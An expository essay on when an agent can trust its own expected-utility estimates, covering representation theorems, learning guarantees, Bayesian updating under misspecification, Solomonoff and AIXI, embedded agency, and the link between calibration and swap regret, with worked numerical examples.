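# Calibration, Knowing What One Knows, and Other Learning Guarantees as Conditions for Acting on Expected Utility

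## What it takes to act on your own expected-utility estimates

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics, statistics and philosophy, of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. According to the theory, an agent, meaning anything that makes choices (a person, a firm, a computer program), should weigh the possible results of each action by their probability and take the action whose results are best on average. Any agent with probabilities and preferences can follow this rule, but the average depends on the agent's own probabilities, and if those are bad, the action with the highest average may be a poor one. Several theorems from learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a learner can predict or act using past data, bear on this problem. Researchers disagree about whether any of them gives an agent good reason to trust its own estimates, and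 about whether an agent needs such a reason at all.

### Probabilities, utilities and best responses

In this setting, a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is that something is true. Two agents can assign different probabilities to the same event without either making a logical mistake, as long as each agent's probabilities obey the usual rules, such as the probabilities of rain and no rain adding up to 1. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome.

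Write P(s) for the probability that the agent gives to a state of the world s, and u(a, s) for the utility of taking action a when s is the true state. The subjective expected utility of a is then

SEU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. It is subjective because P is the agent's own. The number an agent arrives at for an action in this way is its expected-utility estimate for that action. "Estimate" is the right word, since there is also the average that the action would in fact bring over many such cases, and the two can differ.

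*The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on making decisions this way, gives the example of travel insurance that costs $10 and refunds a $500 airfare if the traveller needs it. The traveller puts the chance of needing it at 1%. If dollars stand in for utility, which is a fair approximation when the sums are small relative to the traveller's wealth, buying has a subjective expected utility of 0.01 × 500 − 10 = −5 and declining has one of 0, so the insurance is not worth buying. Buying becomes the better choice when the chance exceeds 2%, the point at which the expected refund equals the price.

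Declining is the traveller's best response to the 1% forecast, meaning that it has the highest expected utility assuming the forecast is true. The best response depends on the forecast, and if the forecast were 4%, it would be to buy.

Now suppose the traveller takes 100 trips, estimates a 1% chance of cancelling each one, declines the insurance every time, and has to cancel four of them. Insurance on all 100 would have cost $1,000 and paid out $2,000. The traveller did the arithmetic correctly each time, but ended up $1,000 worse off than someone who bought every policy without thinking, only because the 1% estimate was too low.

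### What Savage's theorem leaves open

The best-known argument for the expected-utility rule rests on representation theorems, the most famous of which is by the statistician Leonard Savage. In his set-up, as Gaifman and Liu (2015) describe it in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, there is a set of possible states of the world, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain consistency conditions (for example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), then there are uniquely determined probabilities for the states, and utilities for the consequences, such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. An agent that meets these conditions therefore chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, even if it never calculates it.

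Philosophers have debated that "as if" at length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that the theorem's probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that another formula might fit the same preferences and match the agent's psychology better, but add that inference to the best explanation still seems to favour the expected-utility reading. But Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems cannot justify the rules that degrees of belief should be probabilities and that one should maximise expected utility, and that decision theory needs a firmer foundation.

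Savage's conditions require an agent's preferences to fit with one another, but they don't require the resulting beliefs to fit the world. Both camps can accept this gap, and it is the more important one for an agent deciding whether to trust its own estimates. The traveller who says 1% can satisfy every condition, and so can one who says 4%, or one who is convinced that 90% of all trips end in cancellation and buys insurance accordingly. Some hold that such coherence is all the justification that maximising needs, but even if they are right, it did not save the first traveller any money.

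### Learning guarantees, realizability and regret

A learning guarantee is a proved statement about how well a learner will predict or act, under stated assumptions about the world. For a simple example, suppose that every trip has the same chance p of being cancelled, independently of the others, and that the traveller estimates p by the share of past trips that were cancelled. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the estimate misses p by more than ε after n trips is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 trips and an ε of five percentage points, that probability is less than 1.4%, whatever p is.

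This theorem, unlike Savage's, connects the learner's probabilities to the world. But if winter trips fail more often than summer ones, or the airline is sliding into bankruptcy, its assumptions are false and the traveller can conclude nothing from it. Even when the assumptions are true, the guarantee can be of little use for the decision at hand. A margin of five percentage points is too coarse for someone who needs to know whether p is above or below 2%. To get within one point at the same confidence, the inequality requires 25,000 trips. Sharper inequalities for rare events reduce this to a few thousand, which is still a lot of trips.

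Such theorems very often assume realizability, which means that the process generating the data is among the learner's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how its data arise, gives each a starting probability (together, these are its prior), and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. If a traveller considers only constant cancellation rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, realizability fails when the true rate is a constant 4% or changes with the seasons. In either case, the traveller can update flawlessly and still be dividing their confidence among hypotheses that are all false.

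Some guarantees concern what the agent earns and leave its beliefs aside. External regret is how much more the agent would have earned with the best single fixed action. If the agent takes action a_t in round t and the state turns out to be s_t, its external regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max over a of Σ u(a, s_t) − Σ u(a_t, s_t),

with both sums running from round 1 to round T. The traveller who declined 100 times has an external regret of $1,000, or $10 a trip, because the best fixed action was always to buy. A typical guarantee of this kind is that the regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. There are methods that achieve this, choosing partly at random, with no assumption about where the outcomes come from beyond a limit on the size of the payoffs.

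This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because external regret compares the agent only with one action repeated throughout. Someone who could tell from the news which four trips would go wrong would have bought four policies for $40 and collected $2,000. An agent can have no external regret and still do far worse than that.

### The 2019 discussion

In 2019 Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents, published an essay called *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* on the internet forum LessWrong. It examines a proposal for AI systems that are uncertain about what they ought to pursue. Such a system would spread its probability over many candidate utility functions and maximise the average. Demski doubted that this was safe, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of an imperfect measure to go wrong once something optimises it hard. He also considered the obvious reply that once we have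 quantified our uncertainty, maximising the expectation is the best we can do.

Demski responds by asking what the probabilities are supposed to be. The reply is correct if the true utility function is a random draw from the stated distribution, or if the distribution captures someone's precise subjective uncertainty. But a system that people actually build will meet neither condition. Its designers have to hope for a prior that is "good enough", and Demski wants to know in what sense. The *AISC team report*, a 2023 follow-up, makes much the same distinction. According to the report, an agent with an "ideal" belief distribution, one that included all the available information about its goals, would do best by maximising. But no practical agent can reach this ideal, because the prior is difficult to specify and computationally hard to update.

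In the comments, one reader defended maximising, expecting an uncertain system to keep asking its human overseer clarifying questions for as long as the answers were worth having. Demski objected that the questions must stop at some point, perhaps with several hypotheses left that no obtainable evidence can separate, and that the system would then fully commit to whatever scored best on the average of them. The commenter was tempted to accept this. If the AI was well calibrated and had learned all it could from the user, it should go ahead, because "maximizing expected utility is just what you do". The commenter was not entirely comfortable with this answer, and also suggested a more cautious design that would forbid any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some utility threshold, but complained that both the 5% and the threshold were arbitrary.

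Demski replied that nobody had clearly made the case for maximising, without saying that maximising was wrong. Demski suggested that the case might need calibration or some other property from learning theory, perhaps one that no one had yet thought to ask for. This seems the right way to frame the dispute. The commenter's proposal is a conditional, and whether it holds depends on what "calibrated" means.

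### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The two of them were using the word "calibration" differently, as became clear in the same exchange. Demski meant agreement between forecasts and frequencies. Of the events to which a learner gives probability p, a share p should happen. The points on a plot of observed frequency against stated probability should approach a diagonal line as the learner gains experience. For expected values, the average value obtained takes the place of the frequency.

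The commenter meant "knowing what you know" and gave two examples. In the first, the commenter had taken an online quiz and had always been right when extremely confident and right 66% of the time when slightly confident. Demski accepted that as calibration in the frequency sense. In the second, an AI system recognises that it has met something unlike anything it has encountered before, so it widens its range of uncertainty and puts a high value on asking its overseer. Demski thought this was closer to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a separate idea in machine learning. A KWIK learner must either answer accurately or say that it does not know, and there is a limit on how often it may say so.

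A learner can be calibrated without recognizing when a situation is new. Suppose a traveller forecasts a 4% chance of cancelling before every trip and cancels four trips in a hundred. The forecasts match the frequencies perfectly, but one trip is to an island where a volcano has just begun to erupt. The traveller has never faced this situation, yet the forecast is still 4%. One unusual trip barely changes the long-run share, so the traveller's record stays excellent, but it doesn't help on the one trip where it would have been worth stopping to think. Similarly, a mushroom picker may be very good at noticing that a specimen belongs to no species he has met, and still be overconfident about the common ones year after year. Because noticing novelty does not by itself correct a bias in familiar cases, the definition of a KWIK learner also requires accuracy whenever the learner answers.

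So the commenter's conditional can be read in two ways. If "calibrated" means that forecasts match frequencies, the agent has a good average record but may still be wrong in unusual cases, which may be where its highest estimates occur. If it means that the agent recognises unfamiliar cases, the condition is more reassuring but harder to meet, and it leaves open what the agent should do when it recognises one and has nobody left to ask.

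### Sufficient, necessary, attainable

People who ask whether an agent "needs" calibration, or any other guarantee, often run together questions that have different answers.

A guarantee is sufficient if an agent that has it will do well by taking the action with the highest estimate. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, discusses results showing that treating a calibrated model's predictions as correct is the best policy available to a decision-maker who knows nothing else relevant. Once this assumption is spelled out, the claim can seem, in the post's words, to "border on tautological". The assumption fails for the traveller who has both a calibrated 4% and a news report about a volcano.

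A learning guarantee is often unnecessary for a single decision. Suppose the true cancellation rate is 1.5% and the traveller believes it is 1%. The forecast is wrong by a third, but declining the insurance is still correct because both figures are below the 2% at which the choice flips. An error in the estimates matters only when it changes which action has the highest expected utility. This is some reassurance to an agent making one choice with a wide margin, but very little to an agent that will use the same beliefs for thousands of choices with thresholds it cannot foresee. There is also the philosophical question of whether it is irrational to maximise expected utility without a guarantee, which the traveller's losses do not settle.

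A prior that matched the world exactly would be sufficient if anything is, but Demski thinks it is out of reach for an agent that is a small part of the world it models. The commenter doubted guarantees in general because every one they had seen rested on some "unreasonable or impractical assumption about the world", and preferred to hope for a system that could repair its own deficiencies as it improved. Demski granted that such guarantees are often impractical and serve at best as toy models, but had little sympathy for doing without strong arguments. Hoeffding's inequality gives some support to both positions. It assumes a fixed, independent chance, which almost no real series of trips has. But without some theorem of this kind, the traveller has no argument that the next thousand forecasts will be better than the last.

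## What Bayesian updating guarantees, and what happens when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Updating by Bayes' rule has one guarantee that needs no assumption about the world. It concerns log loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If a forecaster gives probability p to what then happens, the loss is ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% forecast therefore has a loss of 0.69 whether or not the event happens, and a 1% forecast of an event that happens has a loss of 4.6.

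### The bounded-loss property

Let h be one of the learner's hypotheses and w its starting probability, or prior weight. Write h(x) for the probability of a whole sequence of observations x according to h, and P(x) for its probability according to the learner. P(x) is the average of the hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by the prior, and no term in that average is negative. So

P(x) ≥ w × h(x), and therefore ln(1/P(x)) ≤ ln(1/h(x)) + ln(1/w).

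The probability P(x) that the learner assigns to a sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gave to each successive outcome, so ln(1/P(x)) is its total log loss. This exceeds the total log loss of a hypothesis h with prior weight w by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is.

This derivation does not depend on where the data come from. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) obtains the same figure for whichever hypothesis does best on the observed data, even though nobody could have identified it in advance. If the traveller considers only cancellation rates of 1%, 2% and 5% and weights them equally, then after any number of trips the traveller's total log loss is at most ln 3, or about 1.1, above that of the best of the three. This holds even if the real rate is 4% or the airline goes bankrupt. But if all three hypotheses are bad, the bound guarantees only that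 the traveller will do about as well as the least bad of them.

Much more follows if the true process is itself one of the hypotheses. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, showed that the learner's forecast will then miss the true probability by more than ε at most ln(1/w)/ε² times on average. With a weight of one third and an ε of ten percentage points, that is 110 times, ever. He also proved a bound for decisions. Suppose that each decision costs between 0 and 1, and that someone who knew the true probabilities would expect to lose L in total. A learner who always takes the best response to its own forecast then expects to lose at most

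L + 2 ln(1/w) + 2√(L × ln(1/w)).

If L is 10,000 and w is one third, the extra loss is at most 212, or about 2%. This comes close to justifying an agent in acting on its own estimates. Hutter assumes realizability and also that the agent's actions do not affect what it will observe. The second assumption is reasonable for someone betting on the weather but quite unreasonable for a central bank.

### Merging of opinions

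In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins asked whether people who start with different beliefs must come to agree if they keep seeing the same data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, presents their theorem and a proof. Suppose two people, Ann and Bob, see the same data, and every event with a positive probability for Ann also has a positive probability for Bob, a condition called absolute continuity. Ann then gives probability one to their forecasts merging, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, including events that depend on the entire infinite future, will shrink to zero.

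The proof uses the ratio of Ann's probability for the data so far to Bob's. From Bob's point of view, this ratio is like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, since its expected next value always equals its present one. A non-negative quantity with this property converges to a limit with probability one. The condition on Ann's and Bob's beliefs ensures that Ann also expects the ratio to converge, and to a finite limit above zero. Once the ratio has nearly stopped moving, new data no longer favour either person over the other, so the two are making nearly the same forecasts.

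*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem, on its Bayesian reading, concerns only what a forecaster believes about the convergence, so it doesn't show that anyone's forecasts approach the truth. To get a result about learning, we have to replace Ann's probabilities with the true process. Bob's forecasts then merge with the truth if he gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process. This condition, called absolute continuity, holds whenever his prior puts positive weight on the true process. According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging.

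The condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is stricter than it looks, though failing to meet it can be harmless. In a simulation in the QuantEcon lecture, two agents watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting 11% heads and the other 89%, and both spread their prior smoothly over all possible biases. The long-run share of heads will be exactly 65%, but a smooth prior gives probability zero to any exact value. The theorem therefore does not apply, and neither agent's forecast of the whole infinite future ever merges with the truth. Their forecasts for the next toss still converge to 65%, which is all an agent needs if it bets on one toss at a time.

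### Certainty of being calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid proved a theorem about a forecaster who announces each evening the probability of rain the next day. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts come from a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, updated on everything seen so far. The theorem applies to any rule that selects test days using only what the forecaster knows the evening before, such as a rule that selects all the days with a forecast close to 30%. The forecaster must be certain that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the share of rainy days among them will match their average forecast in the long run.

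The proof uses the error on each test day, which is 1 if it rains or 0 if it doesn't, minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error is zero on average, given the past. Dawid divides the first error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and adds the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is π²/24. A sum of this kind with bounded variance converges with probability one, so the average of the undivided errors goes to zero.

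The probabilities in this argument are all the forecaster's own. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane, another statistician, gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and must also be certain of being calibrated, but at least one of the forecasts will probably be wrong within a week.

Dawid found the result disturbing. Suppose a forecaster states a median for the maximum temperature each day, and 80% of the temperatures turn out higher. However long this has gone on, the forecaster must still expect half of future temperatures to be higher than the stated medians. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so it seems unreasonable to give miscalibration zero probability, and Dawid wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence "is shaken". He thought forecasters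 should treat their probabilities as provisional and replace them after a bad enough record, although he admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve matters. Kadane was less troubled, since a full prior already specifies how to respond to every possible record, and no finite record settles what happens in the limit. Kadane may be right that the forecaster is not being irrational, but every coherent agent is certain of being calibrated in the long run, including the one with the odd-numbered days, so this certainty is no evidence that any particular agent's estimates are good.

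Dawid shows that under realizability, where the forecaster's model includes the true process and the prior does not exclude it, the forecasts approach the true probabilities under weak conditions and are calibrated in fact. A false model can also produce forecasts that are calibrated overall. For example, someone who treats rainy days as independent, with an unknown constant chance of rain, will end up forecasting the long-run share of rainy days. If rain tends to follow rain, these forecasts are still calibrated overall, but they are too low on the days after a rainy day. Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could avoid all such failures whatever the weather did, and Oakes (1985) proved that no prior can guarantee this. Some methods other than Bayesian updating do produce calibrated forecasts without a correct model.

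### Two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin

*Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what can go wrong without realizability. The posterior can oscillate forever, the probabilities may not be calibrated, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, estimates of hidden variables may be bad, and the agent may fail to identify what causes what. The essay gives no examples, but an example with a single coin is enough to show the oscillation and the miscalibration.

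Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 2/3 and that it does so with probability 1/3, and gives each a weight of one half. Heads is twice as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, and tails is half as likely, so each toss either doubles or halves the posterior odds in favour of the first. If heads are ahead of tails by d, those odds are 2^d to 1. After 100 tosses the standard deviation of d is 10, and 2^10 is 1,024, so the agent will typically favour one of its two false hypotheses by about 1,000 to 1. The odds are at least that lopsided in about 37% of runs.

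Suppose there have been 55 heads and 45 tails, so the agent puts the chance of heads at 0.666. Someone offers it a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the next toss is heads. The agent buys, expecting to gain about 0.07. But the ticket is worth 0.50, so the agent loses 0.10 on average. If the same offer comes before every toss, the agent buys whenever heads are ahead by three or more. Over the first 1,000 tosses, it buys about 440 tickets on average and loses about 44.

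More data does not help. With probability one, the counts of heads and tails from a fair coin are equal infinitely often, and each time the agent returns to its prior. Between these returns, the odds in favour of each hypothesis eventually exceed any limit. The agent is also badly miscalibrated, since only half of the tosses to which it gives a 2/3 chance of heads come up heads. Opinions don't merge either. Suppose a second agent has the same two hypotheses but starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the 2/3 coin. Both agents are certain that they will come to agree, but whenever the counts are equal, one forecasts a 50% chance of heads and the other 63%, as they did at the start.

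The bounded-loss property holds throughout. After the 55 heads and 45 tails, the total log loss of the 2/3 hypothesis is 71.74 and the agent's is 72.43. The difference is just under ln 2, the most it can be. The fair-coin hypothesis would have lost only 69.31, but the guarantee does not cover it because the agent gave it no prior weight. In the long run, the agent falls behind the fair-coin hypothesis by about 0.059 per toss.

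The guarantee also does little to protect an agent's earnings. An agent that was sure of the 2/3 hypothesis would have bought all 100 tickets in that run, paid 60 and collected 55, for a loss of 5. One that was sure of the 1/3 hypothesis would have bought none and lost no money, although its log loss was 78.67, the highest of all. So an agent that predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis may still earn less than it would have by acting on a worse one.

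The agent doesn't notice that the truth is not among its hypotheses because Bayes' rule only compares those hypotheses with one another. A coin with a 2/3 chance of heads gives 55 or fewer heads in 100 tosses only about 1% of the time, and a statistician testing that hypothesis would probably reject it. But 55 heads is about a thousand times less likely under the 1/3 coin, so the agent treats the result as strong evidence for the 2/3 coin.

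The posterior oscillates forever only if the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If one is closer, then in simple cases like this the posterior settles on it, as QuantEcon notes for an agent that believes in one of two distributions when the data come from a mixture of them. With a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, the agent would eventually become certain of the 2/3 hypothesis, buy a ticket before every toss, and lose an average of 0.09 per ticket.

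### Averages, hidden variables and causes

The coin agent's estimate of the average number of heads per toss is off by at most 1/6, but in other cases such an error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an insurer has two models of its yearly claims. Model A forecasts ordinary claims fairly well but puts the chance of a great flood at one in a million per year. Model B is worse on ordinary claims but correctly puts the chance of a flood at one in a thousand. Underrating the flood adds only about 0.006 per year to model A's average log loss. If model A's advantage on ordinary claims is larger than that, the posterior will settle on model A. If a flood costs $1 billion, the true average cost is $1 million a year, but the insurer will estimate it at $1,000. The error grows without limit as the flood gets more expensive, because log loss depends only on the probabilities, so the flood's cost doesn't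 affect which model the posterior settles on.

Estimates of hidden variables can be wrong even when the predictions are excellent. Suppose a man weighs himself every morning on a scale that reads two kilograms too high, and all his hypotheses assume that the scale is accurate apart from random error. He will forecast tomorrow's reading very well and become more and more certain of a weight that is two kilograms too high. His hypotheses include the correct distribution of readings, so the predictive guarantees all hold, but none correctly describes how the readings depend on his weight.

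The same can happen with hypotheses about causes. People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't. Suppose a health agency considers only two explanations, that lighters cause cancer and that lighters have nothing to do with it. The data count heavily against the second, so the agency becomes confident in the first. It can then predict quite well who will fall ill, but confiscating everyone's lighters would not prevent any cancer. Expected-utility estimates depend on what will happen if the agent acts, so this kind of error can make them wrong even when the agent's passive predictions have been accurate.

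### Why a small agent cannot count on realizability

*Embedded Agency* (2019), the survey by Demski and Garrabrant that includes the MIRI essay, compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy is part of the real world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it. An exact model of the world would also have to include Emmy, and therefore the model itself.

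Realizability is an assumption only about the data an agent sees, so an agent can bet on a coin without a model of the whole world, and a casino can satisfy the assumption for its dice with a few lines of arithmetic. But Emmy makes decisions about more than dice, and the more of the world her observations depend on, the less likely it is that any hypothesis small enough for her to hold is exactly right.

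Apart from size, another obstacle is that the truth can depend on what is predicted. MIRI gives the example of someone who has to map an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map will be accurate, however large. Games produce the same problem without any malice. In rock-paper-scissors, each player wants to predict the other and do what the other doesn't expect, so assuming that both have a correct and definite prediction can lead to a contradiction. Game theorists say that a player's prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to the other player's true behaviour. Requiring this of each player is weaker than requiring correct and definite predictions, but it is still surprisingly hard to satisfy when the players are also learning about each other.

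Demski and Garrabrant admit that a small agent might still have the right hypothesis in a sense. It could know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions without being able to work out most of their consequences. But Bayes' rule requires a definite probability for each observation under each hypothesis, so an agent that cannot calculate what its best theory predicts does not know how much an observation should change its confidence in that theory.

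### How close a broad prior comes

The natural remedy is to include more hypotheses. If the coin agent had given 1% of its prior to a fair coin, this hypothesis would typically have become the most probable after about 120 tosses, and the agent would have stopped buying tickets. The bounded-loss property limits the total extra log loss from starting at only 1% to ln 100, or about 4.6.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to a prior that covers every process a computer program could generate. The prior halves a process's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that if the shortest program for a hypothesis has 1,000 bits, a learner with Solomonoff's prior will have a total log loss at most about 693 higher than that hypothesis, up to a constant. Whatever produces the data, even an uncomputable process,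 Solomonoff's predictor does as well as any forecasting method that a computer could run, up to a constant. MIRI therefore describes it as a kind of ideal learning algorithm, which can learn to imitate any other algorithm.

This is a strong reply to worries about prediction, but no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, and practical versions are crude approximations. Forecasts from short sequences can also be almost arbitrary, because they depend on the choice of programming language. An agent with a real computer has to leave out most of the hypotheses, and its bounded-loss guarantee then covers only the ones it keeps.

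The reply is also weaker for decisions. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, combines a prior of Solomonoff's type with expected-utility maximisation, taking the action with the highest expected future reward at each step. According to MIRI, the existing optimality results for its actions all assume realizability. One result applies if the environment is drawn at random from AIXI's own prior. Demski and Garrabrant consider this result fairly trivial because it is almost the definition of AIXI. Another applies to a modified AIXI that randomises some of its actions, in environments that a program with access to random numbers could generate. An unlucky prior can also keep AIXI from ever trying the actions that would correct its mistakes.

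AIXI also falls outside its own hypotheses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a variant that applies Solomonoff's prior to its actions and observations together, as if one program produced both. AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in that prior, so no hypothesis is correct. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns even a rule as simple as each observation copying the agent's last action. These sequences are worst cases, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them. They also show that the predictor does learn any deterministic environment of this type after a standard correction that makes its probabilities add up to 1.

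*Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko 2016) shows that a broad set of hypotheses is not always enough either. For some sets, there is a predictor that does as well as every member on any data, but every Bayesian average of the members falls short by at least a fixed amount per observation on some data. This is compatible with the bounded-loss property because such sets are uncountable, meaning too large for every member to have a positive weight. In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2016) concludes that it is better in practice to enlarge the set until it is sure to include the truth, even if this means accepting some permanent error. If part of a process is not understood, the modeller should allow that part to be anything, and he notes that a good prior for a completely arbitrary sequence of zeros and ones is fair coin tosses, the hypothesis the coin agent lacked. The advice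 seems sound, but it requires the modeller to know which part is not understood.

A reflective oracle can formally restore realizability for agents that have to predict one another. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device, and it answers at random wherever a definite answer would lead to a paradox. An agent with such an oracle can have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that, for a family of AIXI-like agents, the worlds they inhabit together are among the hypotheses they consider. Wyeth and Hutter regard the approach as underrated, partly because a program that ran forever could approximate such an oracle ever more closely. They say its main limitation is that the agents still need unlimited computation. Emmy's difficulty was that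 she is smaller than her world, and a reflective oracle does not help agents in that position.

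## Why calibrated forecasts can be acted on as if they were true

An agent too small to hold a true model of its world may still make calibrated forecasts. For example, a forecaster who wrongly treats rainy days as independent can be calibrated. Calibration is therefore more realistic to expect than realizability. If an agent's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, taking the best response to each one would have given it at least as much utility as any other rule for turning those forecasts into actions.

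### Calibration and swap regret

Suppose someone forecasts the chance of rain every day for T days. For each forecast p they make, let q be the share of days with that forecast on which it rains. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if q = p for every p.

An agent hears each forecast and takes the best response to it. Let u(a, 1) be its utility from action a if it rains and u(a, 0) its utility if it doesn't. Given a forecast of p, its expected-utility estimate for a is

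V(a, p) = p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0).

Swap regret is how much more the agent would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was taken, with another. A replacement rule σ assigns to every action a an action σ(a) that takes its place, which may be a itself. If the agent takes action a_t on day t, and s_t is 1 if it rains that day and 0 if not, its swap regret is

max over σ of Σ u(σ(a_t), s_t) − Σ u(a_t, s_t).

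External regret is measured only against rules that replace every action with a single fixed action, so an agent with zero swap regret has no external regret either.

Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if every agent that best-responds to them has zero swap regret. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit this central result to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who published it in the late 1990s.

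If it rains on a share q of the days with a forecast of p, the average utility of any action a on those days is exactly V(a, q), whatever causes the weather. If the forecasts are calibrated, q equals p, so the average utility of each action equals the agent's estimate for it. The best response has the highest estimate and therefore also the highest average. The days on which the agent takes a particular action consist of one or more groups of days with the same forecast, so replacing that action with another on all of them would not have raised the average utility.

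The argument also covers actions the agent did not take, because the agent can calculate from the weather alone what their payoffs would have been. This is valid here because carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains.

Now suppose the forecasts are not calibrated, and it rains on only 20% of the days with a forecast of 40%. Someone offers the agent a ticket for 0.30 that pays 1 if it rains. The agent buys it, expecting to gain 0.10, and loses 0.10 on average. The agent would also lose on average at any other price between 0.20 and 0.40. If it rains more often than forecast, the agent turns down tickets priced between the forecast and the frequency, which would have made money on average.

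This nearly proves the other direction, but swap regret replaces an action on every day the agent took it, and the agent may have bought the same ticket on other days when it was a bargain. In an example from Hu and Wu, half the days have a forecast of 40% and rain 20% of the time, while the other half have a forecast of 60% and rain 80% of the time. The agent buys the 0.30 ticket every day. Since it rains on half of all days, the agent gains 0.20 a day on average, and never buying would have been worse. No single ticket, whatever its price, gives this agent swap regret.

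The mistake shows up once the agent has a separate action for each forecast. Suppose it can also buy a second ticket for 0.50, so it buys one ticket when the forecast is 40% and two when it is 60%. Buying no tickets instead of one would save it 0.10 on each day with a 40% forecast.

One decision exposes any miscalibration. The agent names a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a payoff of 1 − (a − s)², where s is again 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Its best response is to name the forecast, so different forecasts always lead to different actions. If it rains on a fraction q of the days with forecast p, naming q instead of p on those days would raise the agent's average payoff over them by exactly (p − q)². So if the forecasts are miscalibrated anywhere, at least one best-responding agent has swap regret, which completes the proof.

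### An umbrella and a hundred days

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain on 50 of the days and a 50% chance on the other 50, and both forecasts are calibrated. Carrying an umbrella lowers a commuter's utility by 2, and getting wet lowers it by 10. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the commuter's estimated utility is −2 for carrying the umbrella and −10p for leaving it at home, so the best response is to carry it whenever the forecast is above 20%.

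| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Total utility if left at home | Total utility if carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | −50 | −100 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | −250 | −100 |

The commuter leaves the umbrella at home on the 10% days, carries it on the 50% days, and ends up with −150, the same total the estimates gave in advance. The total would have been −200 if the commuter had carried it every day, −300 if never, and −350 if only on the 10% days.

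The same forecasts work for people with other preferences, even if the forecaster knows nothing about those preferences. A neighbour who loses just 3 from getting wet should carry an umbrella only if the chance of rain is above two thirds. She never carries one and ends up with −90, and she has no swap regret either.

If it had rained on 15 of the 50 days with a 10% forecast, the commuter would have lost 150 on those days instead of 50. The loss from carrying the umbrella would have been only 100, so the swap regret would have been 50.

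### The base-rate forecaster

A second forecaster announces 30% every day. It rains on 30 days out of 100, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated too. The commuter now carries the umbrella every day and ends up with −200. The commuter still has no swap regret, because leaving the umbrella at home every day would have been worse. But the commuter is 50 units worse off than with the first forecaster, who distinguished between the days.

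Zero swap regret means that no other use of the forecasts would have been better. The theorem compares the agent only with policies whose sole input is the forecast, so if the forecast never changes, each of those policies always takes the same action. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) call this limitation "the catch" in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers.

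The commuter may have information that the forecast leaves out. Suppose it rains on half of the cloudy days and a tenth of the clear ones, with 50 days of each kind. A commuter who ignores the 30% forecast and looks out of the window instead can recover the loss of 150. This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which applies only to people who base their decisions on the forecast alone.

Jessica Hullman makes this point about human experts in the 2024 post *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*. Hospitals and other organisations often keep a human in charge of decisions because they expect that person to know things the model doesn't. A doctor, for example, can talk to the patient and notice their mood. If the doctor had nothing to add, the hospital could automate the decision. So calibration alone tends to justify following the model exactly when the expert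 isn't needed. Hullman also cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who show that an expert with extra information cannot always find the best policy by combining that information with the model's calibrated predictions.

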